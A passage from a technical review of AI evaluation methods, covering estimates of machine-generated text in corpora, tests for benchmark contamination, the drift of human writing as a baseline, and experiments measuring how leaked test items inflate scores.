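3. For every sentence *i* in the corpus under study, use the adjectives it contains and lacks to calculate its probability under the human frequencies, *P*ᵢ, and under the machine frequencies, *Q*ᵢ.
4. Find the share *c* that makes the corpus as a whole most probable, which is the value that maximizes Σ ln[(1 − *c*)*P*ᵢ + *cQ*ᵢ].

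Liang tested the method on mixtures of human and generated reviews in known proportions. For three conferences, its estimates of the generated share were within 2.4 percentage points of the true value. The best detector in the comparison was off by up to 11.2 points, though detectors have improved a lot since. In real ICLR reviews, the estimated share rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT's release to 10.6% after it. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant rise.

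These figures are shares of sentences, and they depend on how much the model changed the text. When Liang had a model proofread human abstracts, the estimate rose by about one percentage point. It rose to around 50% when the model restructured the text, and to as much as 97% when the model wrote all of it. An estimate of 10% could therefore mean that models wrote a tenth of the sentences or restructured a fifth of them.

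The human frequencies are a bigger problem. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied the method to journal abstracts from 2021, when the true share should have been close to zero. With one set of human frequencies for all countries and fields, the average estimate was 4.4%. The estimate was below 1% in mathematics and physics but 17% both in economics and management and in the arts, humanities and education. Scholars in those fields already used more of the words that models favor.

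Using separate frequencies for each combination of country and field reduced the standard deviation of the estimates from 5.2 points to 1.6. The average estimate stayed at 4% to 5%, so even a well-matched baseline doesn't bring it to zero. An evaluator should first run the method on old text of the same kind to measure this offset.

Estimates for single documents need even more calibration. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, reports an average estimate of 14.9% for human abstracts and 88.8% for generated ones. If those averages held for a new collection, an average estimate of 30% would mean that about 20% of its documents were generated, from (30 − 14.9)/(88.8 − 14.9).

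The word frequencies of machine text are uncertain too. *Beyond Via* (2026) points out that word preferences vary with the model and the prompt, and it treats a corpus as a mixture of text from several models and prompts. This is more realistic, but it requires estimating more unknown shares from the same words.

### Subtracting the generated text

Suppose a phrase occurs *r* times per thousand sentences in the corpus and *g* times per thousand in generated text. If a share *c* of the sentences is generated, the human rate is

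*h* = (*r* − *cg*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose a phrase occurs 14 times per thousand sentences in a corpus estimated to be 20% machine-generated, and 50 times per thousand in machine text. Of every 1,000 sentences in the corpus, the 200 generated ones would contain 10 occurrences, leaving 4 for the 800 human sentences, or 5 per thousand. If the true share is 25%, the 250 generated sentences contain 12.5 occurrences, leaving 1.5 for the 750 human sentences, or 2 per thousand. Underestimating the generated share by five percentage points therefore raises the estimated human rate from 2 to 5 per thousand.

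| Assumed generated share | Human rate per 1,000 sentences | Machine rate minus human rate | Machine rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.6 | 42.4 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| 25% | 2 | 48 | 25 |
| 28% | 0 | 50 | no finite value |

For shares above 28%, the formula gives a negative human rate, which means one of the inputs is wrong. With an estimated share of 20%, even an error of 2.4 points in that estimate, the largest in Liang's tests on conference reviews, would put the human rate anywhere from 3.6 to 6.3 instead of at 5. If the machine rate is 55 instead of 50, the human rate at a 20% share falls from 5 to 3.75.

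An error in the estimated share of machine text affects some conclusions more than others. Raising the share from 20% to 25% changes the difference between the model and people only from 45 to 48, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the model greatly overuses the phrase. The claim that the model uses it ten times as often as people do is much weaker, because the true figure could be 25 times if the share is 25%. For a phrase that models and people use about equally often, neither the share nor the correction makes much difference.

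The correction can also be circular. Estimating the share of generated text from word frequencies assumes that people still use those words as often as they did before ChatGPT. If people have picked up a phrase from chatbots, the method counts some of their sentences as generated, and the correction then removes the change that the evaluator wanted to measure. Leaving that phrase out of the estimate helps, but people may have picked up the other words too.

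### Searching the training data for test items

To measure benchmark leakage, the evaluator needs to know which test items were in the model's training data. Anyone with access to that data can search it for the items' wording, usually by looking for matching runs of 13 tokens. A 62-token item contains 50 such runs, so if 15 of them occur in the training data, the overlap is 30%.

Whether 30% overlap counts as leakage depends on the threshold researchers choose. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used this search on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and accepted a text as unseen only if its overlap was below 20%. An earlier benchmark allowed up to 80%. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes other versions of the search that tolerate a few mismatched tokens or count only the longest match. Leakage rates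 from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

A search for contamination can find overlap only with the sources it covers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of 450 logic questions shared a 13-token run with the training data, because both had come from the same dataset. The researchers' script had checked their other sources but skipped this one, which they had assumed was reserved for testing. Removing the 175 questions changed scores by between 0.7 and 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model, so no single correction would have worked for every version.

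A word search can miss reworded questions. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, cites evidence that training on paraphrased test items still raises scores, and Cheng and colleagues describe the same effect for models trained on translations of a test. Newer methods compare meanings, sometimes with a language model as the judge (*TRACER*, 2026). They find more paraphrases than a word search, but they still need the training data, which most developers keep private.

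### Testing whether a text is familiar

Evaluators who lack the training data can use membership inference, which looks for signs in a model's output probabilities that it was trained on a text. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) describes two common versions. One measures the text's perplexity, which should be lower if the model has trained on it. The other averages the log-probabilities of the 20% of tokens that the model rates least likely, since even unusual words should get higher probabilities if the model has trained on the text. Both require access to the probabilities that the model assigns to the text.

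A text can be predictable to a model because the model saw it in training or because the text is ordinary. The evaluator therefore compares suspect texts with similar ones that the model has not seen, and the result depends heavily on how similar they are. Many older benchmarks used pages from before the training cutoff as seen texts and later pages as unseen ones. A detection method could do well on these by picking up differences in topic or date.

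Shi and colleagues matched seen and unseen texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by quality and date. The best of 18 methods reached an average AUROC of only 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the texts, AUROCs shifted by up to 0.42. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to recognize than other kinds of text, which is mildly encouraging for checking mathematics benchmarks.

Results are worse for post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) put a version of OLMo 3 through three such stages, using about 2.5 million examples. For each of four tasks, they compared 250 held-out examples with 250 that the model had seen. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.558 across the stages. It averaged about 0.66 after the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, 0.52 for the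 second, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.50, equal to chance, for reinforcement learning.

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why contamination is so hard to detect in the last stage of training, reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model tries its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. It doesn't learn to reproduce a given text, so that text doesn't necessarily become more probable.

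In a test called Self-Critique, the evaluator asks a model to solve a problem and then to solve it a different way. At each token, the evaluator measures entropy, meaning how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the two solutions have similar patterns of entropy, the model may be stuck on a path that earned rewards in training. The test reached average AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.64 on two models. It needs only the probabilities of the top few tokens, which some closed models' APIs provide.

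But Zhang and colleagues found that Self-Critique's AUROC averaged 0.500 across their three stages, which is no better than chance. They argue that small experiments with repeated training on the same items make detection look easier than it is. The earlier results were also imprecise. Tao and colleagues used two sets of 30 competition problems and leaked half of each, so each AUROC they reported has a standard error of about 0.1.

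Leakage can also become harder to detect after it happens. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that later reinforcement learning weakened the detectable traces of leaked items while the inflated scores remained. Paraphrasing makes these detection methods less effective, as it does text search, and *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) reports sharply lower detection scores for reworded items. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that even small wording changes can alter the result of a contamination test.

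Pooling items across a benchmark can turn weak evidence of leakage into strong evidence. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, an AUROC of 0.558 means that leaked items score on average a fifth of a standard deviation higher than clean ones. With 250 items of each kind, that difference is about 2.3 standard errors, which would seldom occur by chance. However, pooling also magnifies any mismatch between the two sets. Classifiers that used only the text, and not the model, reached AUROCs of about 0.53 on Zhang and colleagues' carefully matched data. With 2,500 items of each kind, a mismatch of that size could produce a difference of 3.8 standard errors with no leakage at all.

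### Shuffled orders and matched tests

The order test needs no comparison set. The items in a benchmark file usually have no natural order, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one only by chance. The evaluator joins the items in the published order, measures the probability the model assigns to the resulting text, and repeats this with shuffled orders. If the published order is more probable than each of 99 shuffled orders, the chance of that result without leakage is 1 in 100.

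This is the most rigorous of the tests, because the calculation needs no assumptions about what human writing or unseen text looks like. But as Braun points out, it detects leakage only if the model was trained on the dataset as a file. A model that learned the questions one at a time from forum posts, or in paraphrase, would not tend to assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. The test also requires the probability that the model assigns to text supplied by the evaluator, which a closed model's API may not provide.

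Checking for leakage with a fresh matched test requires only the model's answers. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of new questions commissioned to match GSM8K, an older set of grade-school mathematics problems. According to Braun, its makers matched how many people could solve the problems, the number of steps in the solutions, and the size of the answers. If a model does clearly better on the old set than on the new one, leakage is a likely explanation. The pair is now mostly of historical interest because leading models solve such problems easily, but the design works for any benchmark whose owner can afford a second one.

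Unlike the other tests, this one directly measures how much contamination changes the score. It can also detect when a developer has tuned a model to a benchmark's style without training on its items. However, the two sets of problems are imperfectly matched, and scores vary by chance. If a model solves about 80% of the problems in two sets of 1,000, the difference between its scores has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a gap of less than about 3.5 points is weak evidence.

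### Probes of internal activations

Anyone who can run a model on their own machines can examine its activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes a text. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers, here to separate suspect items from comparison items. It might detect a model's memory of an item even if the model's output probabilities don't reveal it.

Braun says earlier researchers reported good results with such probes, but on texts that also differed by date. The probes reached AUROCs of only 0.54 and 0.52 for items included once or twice in the training data of models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. The comparison items came from the same datasets.

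Braun then built a stricter version that reads the activations before the model is given the answer, because later activations could reflect whether the model can solve the problem rather than whether it was trained on it. This version also subtracts an estimate of how well a probe could separate the items by their surface features. In simulations, the procedure kept false alarms at the intended rate. On real models, the subtracted estimate varied more than the random fluctuations it was meant to be compared with. One result looked significant at *p* = 0.0075, but its *p*-value rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for that variation. The procedure did not detect leakage even in the deliberately contaminated models.

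### What a negative result is worth

A positive result on a contamination test can be close to conclusive, as when Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a code comment from SWE-bench Verified word for word. How much a negative result shows depends on how sensitive the test is. Braun's probes found nothing in models known to have seen the items, so a similar finding for another model would not be evidence of whether its developer had trained on a benchmark.

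Suppose a test detects 30% of leaked benchmarks and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and the evaluator starts with a 50% estimate that a benchmark has leaked. A positive result raises that estimate to 86%, while a negative result lowers it only to 42%. Running several tests adds less evidence than independent tests would, because most of them detect memorized wording and will miss the same paraphrased items.

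An evaluator who reports that a test found no leakage should also report how often the test detects leaks planted on purpose in a model of similar size and post-training. Outsiders can't plant leaks in a closed model, so they have to assume that results from open models apply to it.

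## Can old text stand in for present-day writing?

To estimate or subtract generated text, evaluators need to know how people write without a model's help, and they usually learn this from text written before ChatGPT. Those who favor older archives consider this text close enough to present-day writing, because ordinary prose changes slowly and a slightly old sample by human authors is better than a new one of unknown origin. Those who want newer text reply that people now write about other subjects, in other formats, and partly in phrases they have picked up from chatbots.

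Either side can be right, depending on the feature. If a feature has rate *g* in a model's output, *h*₀ in the archive and *h*₁ in what people write today, the evaluator measures

*g* − *h*₀ = (*g* − *h*₁) + (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

The first bracket is the gap the evaluator wants to measure, and the second is the drift in human writing over time. An old corpus works when the drift is small compared with the gap. But measuring the drift requires present-day text that is known to be human-written, which evaluators lack.

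### What evaluators compare models with

*SlopBench* has one human corpus for each of its four kinds of writing: 50,046 emails from the energy company Enron, 60,000 blog posts, 120,000 tweets, and 250,000 Discord messages from open-source software projects. All predate ChatGPT. No person wrote answers to the benchmark's 112 prompts, so *SlopBench* claims only to measure "distance from a human domain reference." The benchmark can show that a model's emails differ from those of Enron's staff, but not what a person would write today in reply to the same prompt.

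The writers in these corpora hardly used em dashes. The rate is zero in the emails and tweets, and highest in the Discord messages, at 0.041 per 1,000 words. The lowest rate for any model in any of the four kinds of writing is 0.5, about twelve times the Discord rate. But the Pew study counted 0.58 per 1,000 words on web pages from early 2023, slightly more than that model's rate. SlopBench warns that the gap between the human corpora and the models may reflect typography and the age of the corpora as well as style.

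The choice of corpus can also change a model's score. SlopBench gives a construction 0 points at or below the human rate *h* and 100 points at three times that rate or more. A rate *r* in between scores 50(*r*/*h* − 1). A model that uses 1.5 em dashes per 1,000 words scores 100 against the Discord messages, 79 against the web pages from early 2023, and 17 against web pages from early 2026, some of which are generated. The heaviest dash user averaged 16.5 per 1,000 words and would score 100 against any of them.

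In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the opening of a human text to a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and to the chatbot its developer made from it. For each word of a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting at that word that also appears in a 3.5-terabyte index of older text, and averaged the lengths. In scientific abstracts, the average was 12.2 words for the human originals, 8.8 for base models and 6.3 for chatbots. The order was the same in all five genres they tested.

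The index is limited to text from December 2022 or earlier wherever filtering by date was possible. Almost half of it is a selection from Common Crawl labeled 2019–2023, so it may include a little machine-generated text. This hardly matters for comparing base models with chatbots, because both start from the same opening and are checked against the same index.

The human scores are harder to interpret because the index includes the dataset from which the abstracts came, so some of the originals probably match themselves. Human opinion pieces, which the index covers less directly, averaged only 6.1 words, slightly less than the chatbots' abstracts. A new essay can't match itself, so it would probably score lower than an old one even if people wrote both.

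### Drift before chatbots

Human writing was changing before chatbots could have influenced it. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, calibrated the word-frequency method that Liang describes on arXiv abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020. The method estimated that a model had written 15.1% of the sentences, although the true share was close to zero. Part of the error may come from changes in the mix of subjects on arXiv rather than in how people write about any one subject.

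If the drift had been steady, a baseline from 2021 would be off by seven or eight percentage points in 2026. That is only a guess, but an error of that size would obscure many of the shares that evaluators try to measure. An evaluator who uses this method should therefore use the newest text that is still safe, rather than going back to 2010 to be more certain about who wrote it.

### Machine drafting or machine phrasing?

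As with the em dashes on recent web pages, a rise in words that a model uses unusually often can come from machine drafts or from people who have adopted the words. Only the people's writing belongs in a human baseline, but the two look alike in ordinary written text.

*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,619 reports written for one introductory course at Carnegie Mellon University between 2021 and 2025. The reports were unusually well matched because students had the same assignment and choice of four datasets every term. "Enhance" appeared 14 times in the reports from 2021 and 2022 and 122 times in those from 2024 and 2025, a rise from about 11 to 86 per million tokens. "Underscore" went from 0 to 35. Words got longer, and the style changed most in the first and last fifths of the reports, roughly the introduction and the discussion.

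The assignment stayed the same, so a change of topic can't explain these results. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that students consulted chatbots, but they can't rule out that students imitated AI prose they had read elsewhere.

Unscripted speech is better evidence that people are imitating AI, since speakers can't paste in generated text. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22.1 million words from conversational podcasts about science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after. They looked for 34 words associated with AI and found 20 of them. Together, those 20 became about 23% more common, while the change in their synonyms' frequency was not statistically significant. Some of the rise may be due to subject matter. "Align" became 37% more common, but several of these podcasts often discuss AI, where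 alignment is a standard topic.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) have since extended their study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, to 824,634 podcast episodes running up to April 2026. They compared each word with a baseline built from other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its baseline 13 to 18 months after the release. It then fell to 15% below the baseline, around the time people began to mock the word as a sign of AI and OpenAI's newer models stopped favoring it. Use of "boast," "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed elevated.

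They also ran an experiment to isolate imitation. A chatbot played a picture-guessing game with 496 people and used one of two synonyms for each object, such as "mug" or "cup," chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot without realizing it, but it does not show that the words stay with them for more than a few minutes.

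Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, isolated the effect of drafting with AI. In supervised sessions, 211 students wrote an essay on an unfamiliar topic, and only some were allowed to use AI tools. Access to AI raised the detector-flagged share of text by 22.2 percentage points. A week later, everyone wrote another essay without AI, and the difference was gone, so one session with a chatbot had no lasting effect that the detector could find. But all the students had probably read plenty of AI prose before the experiment, and comparing the two groups can't show whether that reading had changed how they all write.

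Not everyone who uses a chatbot has it write for them. In Contractor and Reyes' logs, 56% of the students who were allowed AI had it explain concepts, while 29% had it draft answers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar divide in another randomized trial. When the researchers mapped essays by meaning, heavy chatbot users' essays formed a separate cluster, while essays by people who had only asked for advice or looked things up were closer to those written without AI.

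These studies suggest that drafting explains most of the change in written text, and that imitation has a real but much smaller effect. For example, "underscore" appeared suddenly in the students' reports, but it became less common in Yakura and colleagues' science and technology podcasts, and Anderson and colleagues didn't find it at all. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people may adopt a formal word in writing and never say it aloud.

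### A frozen word count

Robyn Speer ended the word-frequency project wordfreq in 2024 partly because of generated text, but a perfect detector would not have saved the project because Speer had other reasons too. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer objects that most language research now depends on closed data controlled by OpenAI and Google. Authors and website owners have also become wary of anyone who gathers text in bulk, since the collector is probably training a model. Speer didn't want to do work that people could confuse with generative AI or that could benefit it.

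The old counts are still useful as a baseline. A researcher who suspects that chatbots have spread a word can look up how common it used to be and choose words that were then equally common as controls. But the researcher can't tell from the counts why a word has spread, and they don't cover phrases or sentence structure. They also become a poorer guide each year to how common a word is now.

### Measuring whether a text fits its period

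Evaluators don't have to guess how dated a text sounds. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested whether models can write like people from particular years between 1831 and 1930. Modern phrasing can be hard for a reader to spot. A model that explained blood flow wrote of its "primary driver," where a textbook from 1888 has "real cause." All the words existed in 1888, but the model's phrase was rare before 1960. The researchers measured fit in four steps:

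1. They trained a classifier on 66,000 passages from the 1700s to the 2020s to predict when a passage was published.
2. For each answer by a model, they subtracted the target year from the predicted year.
3. They did the same for authentic passages of similar length from within ten years of the target, and found the answer's percentile among them.
4. They measured how far the percentiles of all the model's answers were from an even spread, which is what authentic passages would produce.

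If that distance is *W*, and authentic samples of the same size average *W*₀, then

date fidelity = 100 × (1 − max(0, *W* − *W*₀) / (0.5 − *W*₀))

With *W*₀ = 0.02 and *W* = 0.14, the score is 75. The third step matters because the classifier often misdates a single passage by more than a decade. It makes the same errors on authentic passages, so the comparison largely cancels them.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 on a test of how well its prose fit the intended period. The chat version of Talkie scored 87.7 and sounded about 13 years too modern on average, even though it had trained on old text. However, GPT-6 Astra scored only 23.7 out of 100 on a separate test of whether its prose resembled human writing from the period or a model's imitation. An evaluator needs both tests because a text can fit its period and still not sound as if a person wrote it.

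The same method could show whether a corpus from 2019 is out of date. The evaluator would train the classifier on recent decades and compare the old passages with ones people wrote in 2026. If the percentiles bunched toward one end, the corpus would sound dated. This still requires authentic passages from 2026, but probably only a few thousand, far fewer than a full reference corpus.

### Which uses tolerate an old standard

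Old text is most useful for measuring a detector's false-positive rate, because that measurement depends most on knowing that a human wrote the text. Changes in human writing since then are a problem only if people now write more like models. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 14.9% and 8.9%, respectively, of those from 2023 to 2025. Either some of the recent abstracts contain generated text, or the detectors wrongly flag recent human writing, an error that the old abstracts can't reveal. The first explanation is more likely, because the other studies found much more drafting with models than human imitation of their style.

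*Style as a Confound* (2026) attributes a similar rise to changes in human writing, but its evidence is weak. One of its detectors wrongly flagged 92.7% of older academic texts and 96.4% of newer ones, and a detector with so many false positives can't reveal much. It is also not certain that people wrote the newer texts unaided.

Old text is also good enough to show that a model greatly overuses a phrase, as with the model that averaged 16.5 em dashes. It is a poor standard when models and people use a phrase at similar rates, because a small change in how people write can reverse the result. It is useless for current facts, slang or new genres. For instance, an archive that ends in 2022 has almost no examples of people's instructions to chatbots.

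For the cases in between, evaluators need people and models to do the same tasks at the same time. Supervised writers could answer SlopBench's prompts. Ten 100-word answers to each of the 112 prompts would total 112,000 words and cost about $1,100 at the 2023 crowd-work rate, plus supervision. If em dashes were as frequent as on the web pages of early 2023, the sample would contain about 65, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 25%. The margin would be wider if a few writers used most of the dashes.

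The statistics course could help distinguish text drafted by chatbots from text by students who imitate them. Suppose 200 new students wrote the same report under supervision without AI, at the current average length of about 1,900 tokens. "Enhance" should appear about 32 times across the reports if students had adopted the word themselves, but only about four times, the number expected at the 2021 rate, if chatbots had supplied all the extra uses.

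## How much does contamination change an evaluation result?

Supervised writers and sealed tests are expensive, and whether they are worth it depends on how much a little contamination changes a result. For benchmark leakage, researchers can measure this by deliberately leaking test items to a model and comparing its score with the score of a model that never saw them. Hardly anyone has run the equivalent experiment for generated text in a reference corpus, so evaluators mostly have to calculate the effect instead of measuring it.

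### Leaking answers on purpose

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built a test that a model can't solve through skill. Each of the 2,048 items contains a short program with one value missing, four possible values, and a code that identifies the item. Singh paired each code with one value and kept the list of pairs private, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess. Software puts the model's choice into the program and runs it on hidden data, where only the right value gives the right output every time.

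Half the items use Python and half use SQL, a language for querying databases. For each language, Singh divided the items into two groups and trained a separate version of the same model on the answers to each group. Each answer appeared in the training data 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats. Singh then tested both versions on the whole test. Since the same item is scored with and without exposure, the difference can't come from some items being easier than others.

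| Model | Language | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7 to 8.7) |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9 to 11.5) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0 to 5.6) |

Guessing among four values gives 25% accuracy. If a model has memorized a share *k* of the answers through exposure and has accuracy *u* on the rest, exposure raises its accuracy by *k*(1 − *u*). By that formula, the models memorized only about 4% to 14% of the answers after 64 exposures. A model also gains less from a leak if it could already solve most of the items.

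These effects can't be used as a general correction for leaked benchmarks. Training a model on bare answers just before a test is very different from including them somewhere in trillions of tokens of web text, and an arbitrary pairing is probably harder to memorize than a solution that makes sense. The bigger model gained over three times as much as the smaller one on SQL, but gained less than the smaller one on Python. Singh also trained each version only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

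These effects are also for leaked items only. If part of a benchmark leaks, the whole score rises by the leaked share times the average gain per leaked item. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. A question was flagged if the results contained the correct answer and over 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This was true of 13.8% of all questions and 18.1% of those in science and mathematics, where removing the flagged questions would lower scores by an estimated 5.4 points or so. That implies a gain of about 30 points per flagged question, nearly three times the largest effect in *LeakScale*. The figure could be right for some models, but it doesn't come from an experiment, and questions whose answers are widely available online may simply be easier.

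### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, simulated an accidental leak more closely by training models from scratch. They mixed up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into ordinary web text. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, or about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to the maximum.

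The length of the solutions helps explain why the jump is so sudden. A model that reproduces a memorized solution has to get every token right. With a 99% chance of getting each token right, it will complete a 200-token solution 13% of the time, and with a 99.9% chance, 82% of the time. A multiple-choice question requires only one short answer, so fewer copies may be enough.

For the same reason, random sampling easily disrupts memorized solutions. At a temperature of 0, a model always chooses its most probable next token, while at a temperature of 1 it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on few copies of the benchmark, but cut the scores of models trained on about 1,000 copies by a factor of 40.

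A single leaked copy barely affected the scores. But according to the researchers' extrapolation, it led almost all the models to assign the reference solutions a higher probability than any amount of training on clean text would have. A leakage test based on probabilities can therefore correctly detect a leak that had little effect on the score.

Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. But the largest had only 344 million parameters, and models of this size solve almost none of the problems without contamination. These results can't show how many copies would matter for a leading model, which memorizes more easily but has less to gain because it can already solve the problems.

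### Does further training erase a leak?

Further training on fresh text weakens a model's memory of leaked test items. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens. The first 2 billion tokens included five copies of each of two test sets, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MBPP (Python programming). Scores rose sharply right after this exposure, then fell until the contaminated models showed little or no gap from clean ones.

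The gap came back when the researchers post-trained the models on clean practice problems for the same tasks. It was above 2 points in all but one case and reached 4 points for the smallest model. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so for a model that solves about half of them, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly 4 points if the two scores are independent. A single gap of this size is therefore weak evidence, but the evidence is stronger here because nearly all the gaps are in the same direction.

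The effect of contamination also depended on the kind of post-training. When the models learned by imitating worked answers, the contaminated versions gained an advantage only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on related tests that had not leaked. Some of that advantage may be real skill, but the related mathematics test consists of altered GSM8K problems, so memory could also have helped.

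Schaeffer and colleagues found that, in their models, the effect of training on worked answers depended on how many copies of the test set the model had already been trained on. With more than ten copies, this training made the test solutions less probable, apparently by overwriting the memorized ones. With fewer than ten, it made them more probable, which fits Kocyigit and Yildirim's result for five copies. An audit before post-training can therefore miss a leak that inflates the finished model's score.

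### A correct average with wrong answers

Some researchers try to cancel the effect of a leak by changing how the model generates its answers. To test such a method, they contaminate a model on purpose, apply the method, and compare the model's average score with a clean version's. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the averages can match even if the method hasn't restored the model's original behavior on any question.

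Suppose a clean model solves every question half the time. A method that leaves half the questions at 80% and pushes the other half down to 20% gives the right average, 50%, but every question is off by 30 points. In general, let *U* be the total of all the excesses over the clean model, divided by the number of questions, and let *D* be the same for the shortfalls. Then

gap between the averages = |*U* − *D*|

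average error per question = *U* + *D*

Hou and colleagues trained Llama-2, an older 7-billion-parameter model, on half of the GSM8K test questions and sampled 50 answers to every question. LNE-blocking, a method that suppresses memorized answers more strongly on questions that look more contaminated, had *U* = 0.104 and *D* = 0.084. It reduced the gap between the averages from 0.324 to 0.021, but only roughly halved the average error per question, from 0.379 to 0.188.

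The researchers prefer a harsher measure, which groups questions by how often the clean model solves them and gives each group equal weight. Otherwise, a method that made the model fail everything would look good on the many questions that the clean model rarely solves. By this measure, LNE-blocking lowers the error only from 0.326 to 0.293. The researchers' own method, RailCap, lowers it the most, to 0.191, but that still leaves more than half of the error. RailCap detects when the model falls back on its single most probable answer and then lowers the next token's probability to that of the runner-up.

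When a model has been exposed to a leak, evaluators usually can't check whether the resulting errors cancel out, because they have no otherwise identical model that wasn't exposed. Errors that do cancel might not matter to an evaluator who needs only an average, but they matter to anyone who uses a benchmark to find which problems a model fails on, or who compares scores on part of it.

### Paraphrases and related text

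In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test questions, and it matched the scores of GPT-4, then the leading model. Newer experiments have measured how much of a leak's effect on scores remains when the leaked questions are reworded.

Studies disagree about whether rewording test items removes the effect of contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems without changing the numbers, and the contaminated models' scores fell to 0.04% or less. In *LeakScale*, rewording hardly reduced the effect, which still ranged from 3.2 to 10.3 points. Renaming the tables, columns or data fields in the programs left an effect of 2.8 to 5.6 points. However, *LeakScale*'s reworded items kept the same identifying code and answer, so the pairing the model had memorized was intact and the effect would be expected to persist.

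In a more realistic test, Hou and colleagues also trained models on reworded GSM8K questions with the original solutions, then tested them on the original questions. By their grouped measure, the models' behavior changed 70% to 89% as much as after an exact leak. These models had 12 billion parameters or fewer and were trained on the leaked items five times. Schaeffer and colleagues' much smaller models could probably only repeat memorized text, so a change in wording was enough to disrupt their answers. For models that can do some mathematics, paraphrasing the leaked questions will probably leave most of the effect in place.

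Training on material that only resembles the test can also raise a score. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Large extra training on either test items or other items from the same dataset, then fine-tuned it for the task. In summarization, models trained on test items mostly did about as well as those trained on the other items, so much of the apparent effect of contamination came from practice on similar material. Unlike memorized answers, that practice should also help on a new test of the same kind.

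Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, added four kinds of text to the training of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Here are the scores of two of the smaller ones on GSM8K and on SST-2, a test that asks whether a film review is positive or negative:

| Added text | InstructLM 1.3B, reviews | InstructLM 1.3B, mathematics | Qwen2.5 0.5B, reviews | Qwen2.5 0.5B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
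| None | 29.2% | 4.9% | 73.2% | 15.6% |
| Text on the same subject | 39.2% | 5.4% | 76.3% | 15.7% |
| Text about the benchmark | 41.1% | 5.1% | 78.7% | 15.9% |
| Test items without answers | 94.6% | 13.7% | 81.9% | 30.3% |
| Test items with answers | 94.9% | 12.1% | 90.2% | 31.2% |

In mathematics, related text made almost no difference, while the test items roughly doubled Qwen's score and raised InstructLM's by a factor of about two and a half or more. The review scores are harder to interpret. InstructLM started at 29% on a test with two possible answers, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. It improved just as much from reviews without answers as from reviews with answers. It may have gained more from learning what kind of response the test required than from memorizing answers.

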